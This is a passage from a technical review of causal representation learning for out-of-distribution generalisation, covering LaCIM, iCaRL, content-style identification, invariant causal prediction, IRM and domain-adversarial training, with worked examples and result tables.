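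This example has two changing parameters and needs three environments. In general, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues needs at least one more environment than there are changing parameters. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has two parameters per dimension, so n dimensions require at least 2n + 1 environments.

### What the label adds

The label reduces this requirement in LaCIM. Suppose the label is a one-to-one function of s plus known noise. Subtracting the log densities of the noise-free label gives an equation in s alone:

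α_e s² = α_e′s′² + constant.

Subtracting this from the equation for the image leaves an equation in z alone. We can then solve for each factor separately, so two environments are enough in the small case, provided both variances change between them. The label also determines which recovered factor is s. Sun and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, where the s inferred from a noise-free image must equal the s inferred from its label.

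### The LaCIM graph

LaCIM keeps the basic structure of a CSG and adds a model of where the correlation between s and z comes from. A hidden confounder c influences both factors, and an environment variable d influences c, s and z. The learner observes neither c nor d, but training requires a label for the environment each example came from.

In Sun and colleagues' example, d is the person taking pictures of cats and dogs, and c is the time and weather of each outing. Suppose that 90% of the animals are dogs and 90% of the scenes are grass on sunny mornings, that both figures are 10% on snowy evenings, and that animal and scene are independent within each condition. A photographer who goes out equally often in both conditions gets a correlation of 0.64 between dogs and grass. For one who chooses sunny mornings 90% of the time, the correlation is 0.39. The correlations differ only because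 the photographers go out in the two conditions at different rates.

With R possible values of the confounder, the prior in environment e is

p_e(s, z) = Σ_r P_e(c_r) · p_e(s | c_r) · p_e(z | c_r).

In each term, s and z are independent, so they can be correlated within one environment only if R is at least 2. Allowing this correlation improves on Khemakhem and colleagues' model, which allows none once the environment is known.

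Sun and colleagues assume that the image and the label arise at the same time, with no causal arrow between them. Their example is a clinician who records a diagnosis while performing an ultrasound scan. As with the CSG, this assumption is doubtful when people assign labels afterwards from the image alone.

### The theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that a LaCIM which matches p(x, y) in every training environment recovers both s and z, up to reordering and simple transformations of their components. It also recovers P(y | s). The main conditions are:

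- The image is g(s, z) plus independent noise, and the label is a function of s plus independent noise. Both functions are one-to-one.
- Given c, the factors follow distributions from the exponential family, a large class that includes the Gaussian.
- The confounder has a finite number R of values, and the table of their probabilities in the m environments has full column rank. This requires m ≥ R.
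- The table of parameter differences, taken over all combinations of environment and confounder value, has full column rank for s and for z. This requires mR to be at least one more than the number of parameters of the larger factor.

LaCIM's result is stronger than the CSG theorem, which lets the learned z depend on s. In LaCIM neither factor contains the other, which better justifies treating them as independent at test time. Overlap still matters, because Sun and colleagues exclude the extreme case in which s determines z or z determines s.

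They also prove that the rank conditions hold for almost all parameter values once there are enough environments. Exact failure is therefore unlikely, but the conditions can still come close to failing. Suppose the confounder has two values, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 in one environment and 0.99 and 0.01 in the other. The determinant of the table of probabilities is then −0.04. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1 in one environment and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, the determinant is 0.8. Both tables have full rank, but with limited data the small difference between environments in the first makes the solution much more sensitive to sampling error.

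Class labels need separate treatment because a label with two or three values cannot be a one-to-one function of a continuous s. Sun and colleagues prove that models satisfying the original theorem can approximate any sufficiently smooth LaCIM with class labels as closely as desired. This is a weaker guarantee, since a model can be close to an identifiable one without being identifiable itself. In the small case without labels, for instance, the factors cannot be recovered when their variances change in step, even though a slight adjustment would put the variances out of step.

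### Training, and prediction by search

LaCIM's training objective is the CSG's evidence lower bound, summed over the environments. Each environment has its own prior p_e(s, z) and inference network q_e(s, z | x), while the decoder p(x | s, z) and the label model p(y | s) are shared. The priors therefore have to account for a change in how often dogs appear on grass, because the model cannot use a different label rule in each environment.

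A picture from a new environment has no inference network of its own, and each trained network reflects the prior of its own environment. Sun and colleagues bound how much this can matter. For the same image x, the expected labels in environments 1 and 2 satisfy

|E₁[y | x] − E₂[y | x]| ≤ max|h′| · max|π_x′| · Var₁(s | x).

Here h(s) is the expected label given s, and π_x(s) is the ratio of the two environments' probabilities for s given the image. As with the CSG, the prior matters only if the image does not fully determine s.

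LaCIM therefore predicts without any of the training priors:

1. Search for the s and z that maximise log p(x | s, z), with a term that keeps both from growing too large.
2. Discard z and choose the label with the highest p(y | s).

The search starts from the best of several sampled points and then takes 50 gradient-based optimisation steps. Test accuracy on Coloured MNIST kept rising as the search went on, but Sun and colleagues chose 50 steps to save time.

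In the noisy example from the discussion of the CSG, x₁ = s + noise and x₂ = z + noise. The best training predictor used both x₁ and x₂ and left 40% of the variance of s unexplained. If the correlation between s and z changes from 0.8 to −0.8, the same predictor leaves 86% unexplained. The search, with a suitable size penalty, returns x₁/2 and ignores x₂. This leaves 50% unexplained in both cases, so it is less accurate than the training predictor when the correlation persists but more accurate when it reverses.

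The size penalty acts like an independent Gaussian prior on s and z, so the method resembles CSG-ind. But CSG-ind averages over the possible values of s and z for an image, while LaCIM uses only one set of values. If an image could show a 3 or a 5, LaCIM's search picks the values that let the decoder reproduce the image slightly better, however rare the corresponding digit is.

### How many environments the experiments had

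With two environments, the condition m ≥ R allows at most two confounder values. Then mR is at most 4, which allows at most three parameters per factor. A Gaussian dimension whose mean and variance both change uses two of them, so s could have only one such dimension.

The networks were far larger. The table compares m² − 1, the most parameters that the count allows, with the number each factor has if every dimension has its own mean and variance. The sizes come from the supplement to Sun and colleagues' preprint. For NICO, a set of animal photographs, the table assumes the same latent size as for the Alzheimer's scans because the two models use the same network design.

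| Task | Environments | Dimensions per factor | Parameters per factor | Most the count allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 2 | 32 | 64 | 3 |
| Alzheimer's scans | 2 | 64 | 128 | 3 |
| Fake-video detection | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3 |
| NICO, 8 environments | 8 | 64 | 128 | 63 |
| NICO, 14 environments | 14 | 64 | 128 | 195 |

Only NICO with 14 environments can meet the theorem's condition, and only if the confounder has at least 10 values. But the fitted model seems to have had no such confounder. The prior that Sun and colleagues describe for the Alzheimer's network is a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which makes s and z independent within each environment. That corresponds to a confounder with a single value (R = 1), for which the theorem requires one more environment than parameters, or 129 for a factor with 128 parameters. This prior also could not represent the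 correlation within an environment that the confounder was introduced to explain.

Because these tasks fail the count, the theorem cannot explain the accuracies on them. The failure does not prove that the learned s contained z, since the theorem's conditions are only sufficient and other assumptions might also keep z out of s.

A simulation by Sun and colleagues is closer to the theory's setting. They generated data with two dimensions each for s and z, then measured how well the learned components correlated with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Training on pooled data gave average correlations of 0.41 for one factor and 0.71 for the other. These rose to 0.63 and 0.84 with three environments, and to 0.71 and 0.84 with five, although the total number of samples stayed the same. Separate environments therefore helped, but recovery was still imperfect with five. The simulation also differed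 from the theorem in using a continuous confounder, whereas the theorem assumes one with a finite number of values.

Sun and colleagues say the number of environments may be a drawback of their method. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) are more critical and consider the need for many diverse training domains usually restrictive in practice. They propose handling new distributions without explicitly recovering the causal feature.

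### How much the split contributed

Sun and colleagues tested LaCIM on three kinds of data:

- NICO, with photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow. In training, cats tended to go with grass and dogs with snow, to a degree that varied between environments. The test set reversed this.
- A version of Coloured MNIST in which colour agreed with the label 95% of the time in one training environment, 99% in the other and 10% in the test.
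- Brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease, with three classes: healthy, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's. One experiment divided the patients into environments by age, another by the level of tau, a protein linked to the disease.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 10 runs. IRM (invariant risk minimisation), by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which one classifier is best in every environment. "No split" is LaCIM with all hidden factors allowed to affect the label. The last column is LaCIM's lead over that control.

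| Test | ERM | IRM | No split | LaCIM | Gain from the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO, 8 environments | 60.3 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 2.8 |
| NICO, 14 environments | 59.3 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 2.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 91.9 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Alzheimer's, by age | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| Alzheimer's, by tau | 64.3 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 0.7 |

LaCIM had the highest accuracy on every test, but the share of its lead over ERM that came from the split varied. With 14 NICO environments, the split contributed 2.1 of the 7.1 points and the rest of the model contributed 5.0. With eight environments, the split contributed almost all of the 2.9-point gain. These contributions are larger than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that splitting added to the basic CSG on real images, though the tasks differ.

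The Coloured MNIST result is the clearest because the 3.0-point difference is large compared with the variation between runs. However, this version of the dataset has no label noise. The digit's shape completely determines the label, so a perfect score is possible and even ERM reaches 91.9%. In the standard version, a rule based on shape cannot exceed 75%, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

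Sun and colleagues left out the label noise deliberately. They argue that flipping labels at random makes the digit a correlate of the final label rather than its cause, which puts the task outside LaCIM's scope. In a supplement, they tried the noisy version after adding a penalty for differences between environments. That model scored 67.6% with two environments and 69.5% with four, against 67.2% and 69.4% for IRM. With only three runs each, these differences are negligible.

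The evidence from the brain scans is thin. The dataset has 317 scans, and splitting it by age leaves 63 for testing. LaCIM's lead of 1.1 points over the unsplit model is therefore less than one scan per run. Always answering "mild cognitive impairment" would score 55.6%, so no method did much better than a trivial rule. The test patients averaged about 82 years old, compared with 69 and 73 in the two training environments, and age may change how a brain looks in ways that the model's fixed mechanisms do not cover.

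Sun and colleagues tested the separation more directly in a smaller experiment, using 120 composite images that each placed the animal from one NICO photograph into the scene from another. LaCIM classified 55% of them correctly, and the other five methods scored between 49% and 50%. Guessing would score about 50%, with a standard error of 4.6 points, so LaCIM's result is barely distinguishable from chance. A model that had isolated the animal ought to do well on these images. The composites may look unnatural enough to confuse any network, so the test cannot show whether s contained the background, but it gives little support to the claim that s had captured the animal.

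Images generated by the model are more encouraging. On Coloured MNIST, changing s while holding z fixed gradually turned a 0 into a 7, and changing z turned the digit from red to green. The two factors are easy to tell apart by eye in this simple case.

### iCaRL: recover every factor, then choose the causes

LaCIM rules out an arrow from the label to z. iCaRL allows one, which makes it suitable for data such as standard Coloured MNIST, where the colour is based on the final label. Lu and colleagues start from an example used by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which one factor causes the label and the label causes another:

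y = s + noise and z = y + noise.

Suppose the noise in y has variance 1 in environments A and B, while the noise in z has variance 1 in A and 9 in B. The best linear predictor in A is ½s + ½z, with a mean squared error of 0.5. In B the same predictor has an error of 2.5 because z is noisier there. Predicting from s alone gives an error of 1 in both. Anyone observing s and z directly would see that only the rule based on s stays the same across environments, but the learner observes only a nonlinear mixture of the two.

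iCaRL deals with this in three stages:

1. Recover all the hidden factors with an extended identifiable variational autoencoder.
2. Use independence tests to find which factors are direct causes of the label.
3. Train a classifier on those factors alone.

Lu and colleagues make four assumptions about the causal graph. Every hidden factor depends on the label, the environment or both. The graph has no cycles. Once the factors are known, the image carries no further information about the label or the environment, so p(x | s, z) is the same in every environment. Once the label's direct causes are known, the environment carries no further information about the label. The last assumption can be relaxed so that only the average label given those causes has to stay the same, which lets label noise vary between environments.

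Apart from these conditions, the factors may affect each other in any way. A non-causal factor can be an effect of the label or be linked to it through other factors. For simplicity, Lu and colleagues exclude confounders that are not among the modelled factors. LaCIM allows such a confounder between s and z, so neither graph is more general than the other.

### A prior that allows dependence

In iCaRL, the prior depends on an extra variable made up of the label and the environment. This rules out the factorised prior of Khemakhem and colleagues, because conditioning on the label can make independent causes dependent. For example, if a label is the sum of two independent causes, then among examples with the same label, a high value of one cause implies a low value of the other. Lu and colleagues therefore use a more flexible exponential family for p(s, z | y, e), in which the factors can depend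 on each other, and prove that the factors are still identifiable up to simple transformations.

This flexibility adds parameters, so two Gaussian factors have five: two means, two variances and a covariance. Identifying the factors then takes at least six combinations of label and environment, by the counting argument from the small case. A two-class problem with two environments provides only four. More classes or a continuous label would make the requirement easier to meet, so iCaRL can sometimes need fewer environments than a method that uses the environment alone.

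### How independence tests identify causes

The fourth assumption about the graph suggests a test. If a set of factors contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects, the label should be independent of the environment once those factors are known. In the example above, s passes this test but z does not. If s has variance 1, the best prediction of the label from z alone is ⅔z in environment A and (2/11)z in environment B, so the label still depends on the environment once z is known.

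Relations among the factors provide more evidence. Two causes that were independent become dependent once the label is known, as in the sum above. Two effects of the label, however, are correlated in the data as a whole but can become independent among examples with the same label. Lu and colleagues go through all the possible graphs and prove that all the direct causes can be discovered.

In the reported experiments, iCaRL outperformed a variety of other methods on synthetic and real-world data. However, higher final accuracy does not show whether the tests chose the right factors, because each stage relies on the one before and a mistake can be hard to detect later.

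If the autoencoder leaves some factors mixed, the tests can't correctly classify those factors as causal or non-causal. For example, the rotated factor (s + z)/√2 combines s, which causes the label, with z, which does not. A strict test would reject this factor and lose the information about s, while a lenient test would accept it and bring z into the classifier.

Finite samples cause errors even when the factors are right. If ten factors are each tested independently at the usual 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Missing a cause also affects the remaining tests. If the missed cause's distribution differs between environments, the label will still seem to depend on the environment, and a correct set of the other causes will look wrong.

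The inference network also cannot be used directly at prediction time, because it takes the image, the label and the environment as inputs. For a new image, the label is unknown and the environment may not have been in the training data. The factors must then be inferred from p(x | s, z) in another way, for example by a search like LaCIM's, and the classifier receives any error in them. LaCIM avoids the selection stage because its label model uses s from the start, but it cannot correct its graph if the label influences z.

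Prediction also doesn't require recovering every factor separately. *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) aims only to recover the label's hidden cause as a block, without separating its components. The method then learns the distribution of the label given that block, so it needs no tests to choose among individual factors. It is designed for multi-source domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from several environments and unlabelled inputs from the one where it will be used.

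## Separating content from style with paired views or multiple domains

Some methods recover a block of hidden factors without labels by looking for the part of the input that stays the same while the rest changes. Researchers call the stable part content and the changing part style. One approach compares two views of the same input, and another compares domains. These definitions don't depend on a label, so the content may not be the causal factor s.

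### Why a block is enough

Let c be the content and t the style, so that x = g(c, t). In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues say that an encoder block-identifies the content if its output is h(c) for some invertible function h. The output keeps all the information in c because h is invertible, and the style does not affect it because h takes only c as input.

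Suppose the content c consists of an animal's leg length a and neck length b, and the encoder outputs a + b and a − b. Neither number is a real trait, but a classifier can recover the leg length by halving their sum. In general, if the encoder outputs an invertible function h of the content, a classifier can undo h and then apply P(y | c), so it loses no accuracy. If the encoder instead outputs only a + t, where t is the brightness of the background, no function of that number recovers a.

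The CSG theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for s. However, h can be any smooth invertible function, and in practice a strongly curved one may take many labelled examples to undo.

### Two views of the same input

Data augmentation makes random edits to an image, such as cropping or recolouring it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues model the edited image as g(c, t̃), with the same content as the original and a new style. Their theorem has four main conditions:

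- The mixing function g is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- Almost every combination of content and style has positive probability density, which is the overlap condition again.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and its new value can fall anywhere close to the old one.
- The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables.

The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other, and even allows content to cause style, so it still applies when the two are spuriously correlated. It also needs no labels. The pairs supply the information that Locatello and colleagues proved is missing from unlabelled single images.

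The encoder f maps each image to numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x̃ is the edited image and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The first term, alignment, penalises any output that differs between the two views. On its own it would accept an encoder that gives every image the same output, but such an encoder has an entropy of minus infinity. An encoder that drops part of the content gives up spread, while one that includes style pays in alignment.

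The proof starts from the fact that entropy on this range is at most 0, a value reached only when outputs are uniformly distributed. The objective therefore cannot go below 0. Some function of the content alone has uniform output, so this minimum is attainable. Any encoder that attains it must have perfect alignment. If its output depended on style anywhere, some edits would change the output, and alignment would not be perfect. The output is therefore a function of the content c alone, and von Kügelgen and colleagues use its uniform distribution to show that this function is invertible.

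Augmentation has an advantage over learning from a single distribution because its penalty for mixing content with style doesn't weaken as the two become more correlated. Suppose an output equals c + a·t, where c is content and t is style, and the edit adds noise of variance v to t. The average squared difference between the views is then a²v, however strongly c and t are correlated in the data. In the CSG, the penalty for mixing vanishes as the correlation approaches 1.

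In practice, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the two views of an image together and pushes different images apart. With many images to compare, this loss approximates the objective above. They simulated five content and five style variables and measured R², the share of variance that a regression on the learned outputs explains. For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting.

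When style was predicted from the encoder's outputs, R² was 0.07 if all the variables were independent and 0.80 if content influenced style. The 0.80 does not necessarily indicate leakage, because content alone can partly predict a style that depends on it. But R² was 0.37 when variables were correlated only within each block. Content carries no information about style in that case, so some style must have leaked into the outputs. Leakage also occurred when the encoder had more outputs than there were content variables, because encoding style in the extra outputs raises the entropy.

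### Content is whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged

Suppose the edits to Coloured MNIST images shift and tilt the digits but never change their colour. Shape and colour are then both content, and an encoder that satisfies the theorem keeps both. A classifier trained on its outputs would still rely on colour, as ERM does. Random recolouring would make colour style and leave only shape as content, but whoever chooses that edit must already know that colour is the spurious factor. In a task such as grading tomatoes by ripeness, the same edit would remove the causal factor.

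Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with Causal3DIdent, rendered images of seven kinds of object, each under a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. They trained encoders with eight outputs on different kinds of paired views and measured which properties the outputs could predict. The table gives the score for object class, where guessing would give about 0.14, and R² for the other properties.

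| How the two views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| New positions, scene rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Cropping leaves colour unchanged, so the encoders trained on crops kept the background hue perfectly. With small crops, they kept almost nothing else, and the class score fell to chance. Only combining crops with colour distortion isolated the class.

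The theorem does not predict the loss of class information, since cropping an image of a horse does not change its class. When von Kügelgen and colleagues moved the objects and lights in the scene and rendered it again, the encoder kept both class and background hue, as it should. They suggest that edits to the finished image fit the theory less well, because they change several factors together and can produce images that the renderer never would. So even an augmentation that preserves the causal factor may not make the encoder learn it.

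Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, also argue that a model trained on pairs can learn non-causal factors. They treat one view as a label for the other. If every image in a training batch has a different background, for example, the background alone is enough to match the views. They propose choosing batches so that the non-causal factor is independent of the view that serves as the label. They first have to estimate that factor with a generative model, which brings back the identification problem.

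### Many domains without pairs

For many kinds of data, no one can produce a second view with the same content. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead uses unpaired images from several domains. It assumes that the distribution of content is the same in every domain while that of style changes, and that all the hidden components are independent within each domain. Under these assumptions, a model that reproduces the distribution of images in every domain block-identifies the content, provided the domains vary enough.

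Under this domain-variability assumption, any statement about an image that depends at least partly on its style must be true more often in one domain than in another. This applies to "the picture is dark" and also to "the picture is dark and shows a horse". The proof uses the assumption to show that the learned content doesn't depend on style. If it did, some statement about the learned content would depend on style too, and would be true more often in one domain than in another. But that is impossible, because the learned content has the same distribution in every domain.

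A simple violation is a watermark that appears on 10% of the images in each collection. Its frequency doesn't differ between collections, so a model can treat it as content.

Kong and colleagues consider violations very unlikely when there are many sufficiently different domains, but some can occur however many domains there are. Suppose the content c has two independent Gaussian components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model learns c rotated through the angle t. As in the earlier rotation example, the rotation leaves the joint distribution of the components unchanged, so the learned content has the right distribution in every domain and is statistically independent of t. The model therefore fits all the domains perfectly, even though changing the style can change the learned content.

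This construction violates the theorem's domain-variability assumption, so it does not contradict the theorem. The event that the first rotated component is positive depends on style but has probability ½ in every domain. With the rescaling from Locatello and colleagues' proof, the same construction works for any content with two or more independent continuous components, so the assumption is much stronger than it looks. Paired views would rule out the rotated solution, since the two views share c but differ in t. Labels could also provide evidence against it, because the rotation makes c harder to use, but the theorem does not use labels.

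In a simulation with this kind of two-dimensional Gaussian content, Kong and colleagues found that R² for the content rose from 0.59 with three domains to 0.74 with five and 0.85 with nine, though recovery was still incomplete.

Their assumptions also rule out the spurious correlation that prediction from causal factors is meant to guard against. Content and style are independent within each domain, and content has the same distribution in every domain, so the two are also uncorrelated in the pooled data. Cows, for example, could not appear on grass more often than other animals do. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, restate the conditions separately for each label, which lets the background depend on the class, and then look for ways to use the discarded style block.

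Kong and colleagues also keep the style. They assume that each domain transforms a common underlying style in its own way, so they undo that transformation and predict the label from the content and the common style. With unlabelled images from the test style available in training, their method averaged 93.5% accuracy on PACS, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method.

The classification loss alone gave 82.1%. Most of the gain came from a term that rewards confident predictions on the unlabelled test images, which raised this to 92.0%. The generative model, the part covered by the identification theory, added the last 1.5 points. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it added 0.4 points. The theorem requires nine domains to recover the four style dimensions that the method used, but PACS has only four domains. This requirement is related to the diversity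 condition for LaCIM and iCaRL.

Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, relax some of these requirements. They assume independence only between the content block and the style block, and their theorem can hold with two domains. They also do not need to know the size of each block, because they penalise the number of style dimensions in use so that spare ones do not absorb content. But they keep the domain-variability assumption, so the rotated solution is still a problem.

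### Differential independence

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) drops the assumption that content and style are statistically independent. It also avoids an alternative from earlier work, which required the hidden variables to affect separate, limited parts of the data. Instead, it assumes a mixing function under which a small change in content and a small change in style move the image in directions orthogonal to each other, where the image is treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel.

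A two-pixel image with x₁ = c + t and x₂ = c − t satisfies this condition. Changing c moves the image in the direction (1, 1) and changing t moves it in the direction (1, −1), and the dot product of these directions is 1 − 1 = 0. Both pixels depend on both factors, and c and t may be correlated. If x₂ were c alone, the directions would be (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are not orthogonal.

Real images may satisfy the condition for some factors but not others. Dimming the light scales down every pixel, while moving a bright object across a black background leaves the total squared brightness unchanged, so these two changes are orthogonal. Enlarging the object increases that total, so this change is not orthogonal to dimming.

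Their theorem requires orthogonality only to recover the style. Recovering the content still relies on domain variability and on matching the distribution of images in each domain. If the directions are up to an angle ξ away from orthogonal, the bound on how much content leaks into the learned style grows with sin ξ, but the guarantee for the content does not change. For a classifier that uses only the content, the theorem therefore adds little except that it allows content and style to be dependent.

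The constraint may be more useful than one would expect from the theorem, because it excludes the rotated solution. In that solution, changing the learned style also rotates the content, so part of the resulting change in the image lies in the content directions.

Timilsina and colleagues tested the method on image generation. They used a two-domain version of MNIST in which the style was the colour of the digit in one domain and the colour of the background in the other. Both colours depended on which digit was shown. Their generator could change the digit while keeping the colour, but a version of Shrestha and Fu's method could not do this consistently.

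They also translated photographs between domains, for example by giving a dog the pose of a cat. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). On AFHQ, a set of animal faces, the distance was 7.1, against 10.5 for the best competitor. On CelebA-HQ, a set of human faces, it was 12.9, against 14.3. Without the orthogonality penalty, the generator preserved the pose reasonably well but often changed the breed, which fits the theorem, where the penalty matters mainly for style. These scores measure image quality, not how well a classifier would do with the recovered content.

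### Whether content is the part that determines the label

In the AFHQ experiments, the domains are cats, dogs and wild animals, so the content is the animal's pose, and the style includes its species and breed. A classifier that has to name the species would therefore need the style. The content has the same distribution in all three domains, so a classifier that used only the content could do no better than always naming the most common species. The content would, however, help predict which way an animal is facing.

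Content matches the causal factor only if the domains differ in everything irrelevant to the label and match in everything that determines it. Photographs, paintings and sketches of the same objects nearly meet this condition. Hospitals may not, even if the label is a disease and the scanners are the only technical difference. If 30% of patients have the disease in one hospital and 5% in another, the distribution of its visible signs differs between the two, so the signs count as style under Kong and colleagues' definition. The CSG and LaCIM allow this difference because they define s by its effect on the label. Paired views also allow it because both views of a scan show the same patient, however common the disease is.

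## Invariance methods that do not recover the factors: IRM and domain generalisation

The methods described so far recover s, or some block of hidden factors, and then predict from it. An older approach trains a predictor directly, without recovering any factors, and requires its relation to the label to be the same in every environment. The hope is that no predictor based on a spurious correlation can meet this requirement. Much of this work belongs to domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on labelled data from several domains and then applied to a new one.

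### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider the simpler case in which the learner observes the candidate causes themselves, such as the activity of individual genes. They assume that the label is a fixed function of its direct causes plus noise with a fixed distribution. A change of environment may alter all the other variables, but it must not act on the label directly. Under these assumptions, the distribution of the label given its direct causes is the same in every environment.

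Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses this property to search for the causes:

1. For every subset of the variables, test whether its relation to the label is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that all of these subsets share.

The example used for iCaRL shows how this works. In it, y = s + noise and z = y + noise. The noise in y has variance 1 in both environments, while the noise in z has variance 1 in environment A and 9 in environment B. Suppose also that s has variance 1 in A and 4 in B.

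| Subset | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Test with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, with error 2 | 0, with error 5 | Fails |
| s | s, with error 1 | s, with error 1 | Passes |
| z | 0.67z | 0.36z | Fails |
| s and z | 0.5s + 0.5z | 0.9s + 0.1z | Fails |

Only the subset containing s passes, so ICP reports s. If s had variance 1 in both environments, the label would have the same overall distribution in both, and the empty subset would also pass. The two passing subsets would share no variables, so ICP would report nothing.

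Because of this caution, if each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the chance that ICP reports any non-causal variable is also at most 5%. The true set of causes passes with probability at least 95%, and whenever it does, the variables shared by all passing subsets must lie inside it. The guarantee holds even if the environments are too similar to be informative, in which case ICP reports few variables or none, and with a single environment it has no basis for reporting any.

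ICP does not carry over to images. It tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable, passing a million at 20. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that a causal graph over pixels makes little sense. They object, too, to the requirement that the noise in the label have the same distribution everywhere. If one hospital records diagnoses less reliably than another, ICP rejects even the correct set of causes.

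### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation Φ(x), which a classifier w turns into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error R_e than w.

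The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a given Φ requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment. With squared loss or cross-entropy, the constraint requires the expected label given Φ(x) to be the same function in every environment. The noise around that expectation may vary, so IRM tolerates the unreliable hospital. A representation that ignores the image can also satisfy the constraint, so the objective includes the error term to rule it out.

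Since the two-level problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty in practice. They let Φ output the prediction itself, fix the classifier at the number w = 1, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all the predictions by the same factor would not reduce the error there. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

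The penalty is easy to calculate in the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, where shape, colour and label are coded as +1 or −1 and R_e is half the mean squared error. For a prediction c·colour, the derivative is c² − 0.6c in the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and c² − 0.8c where it matches 90% of the time. Only c = 0 makes both zero. For a prediction c·shape, the derivative is c² − 0.5c in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes the penalty zero.

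Colour still has the lower error in training. The compromise 0.7·colour has a total error of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for 0.5·shape, and its penalty is only 0.0098. With the penalty included, 0.5·shape therefore has the lower total only if λ is greater than about 24.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on the actual images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
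|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75 | 75 |

IRM came within about six points of the accuracy of a network given no colour information. Its outputs were not perfectly invariant, especially at the extremes, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to having few examples there.

The penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces because it measures only whether rescaling the output would reduce the error. Suppose shape matches the label 90% of the time instead of 75%. The prediction 0.625·shape + 0.331·colour then has a derivative of zero in every environment, however strongly colour correlates with the label. It also has a lower training error than any prediction from shape alone, so IRM with this penalty would select it over them for any λ. If colour's agreement with the label drops from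 90% to 10%, the error of this prediction rises from 0.12 to 0.38, while that of the best shape-only prediction stays at 0.18. Kamath and colleagues analysed failures of this kind in the two-bit problem.

### Domain-adversarial training

Other methods require the features themselves to have the same distribution in every domain, a requirement that does not involve the label. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the domain from the features, and the feature extractor learns to make those predictions fail. If the predictions are no better than chance, the features carry no information about the domain.

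This causes errors when label frequencies differ. In the two-hospital example from the end of the previous section, 30% of patients have the disease in one hospital and 5% in the other. If every scan clearly shows whether the patient is ill, perfect prediction from the scans is possible. But if the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses only those features must give a positive diagnosis to the same share q of patients in each. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.30| in the first hospital and |q − 0.05| in the second. These add up to at least 0.25, so the average error is at least 12.5%. Always answering "healthy" would have an average error of 17.5%.

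Matching the features can even increase the use of z. To equalise the distributions, the extractor has to make some healthy patients in the second hospital look ill, or some ill patients in the first look healthy. It can do so by using the marks each hospital's scanner leaves on the image to tell the hospitals apart.

A class-conditional variant matches the features among patients with the same label, which removes the problem with label frequencies. Arjovsky and colleagues say this variant could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does, because the digits in each class have the same distribution in every environment. It would fail if those distributions differed, as they would in the hospital example if one hospital saw mostly early cases and the other mostly advanced ones. Which of these requirements is appropriate depends on the causal graph.

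Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that many algorithms produce features that are invariant across the training domains but not across unseen ones.

### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gave the first formal analysis of IRM for classification. In its model, the label is +1 or −1, and s and z are Gaussian with means that change sign with the label. The mean of s is the same in every environment, but the mean of z varies. The learner observes a one-to-one function of s and z and has unlimited data from each environment.

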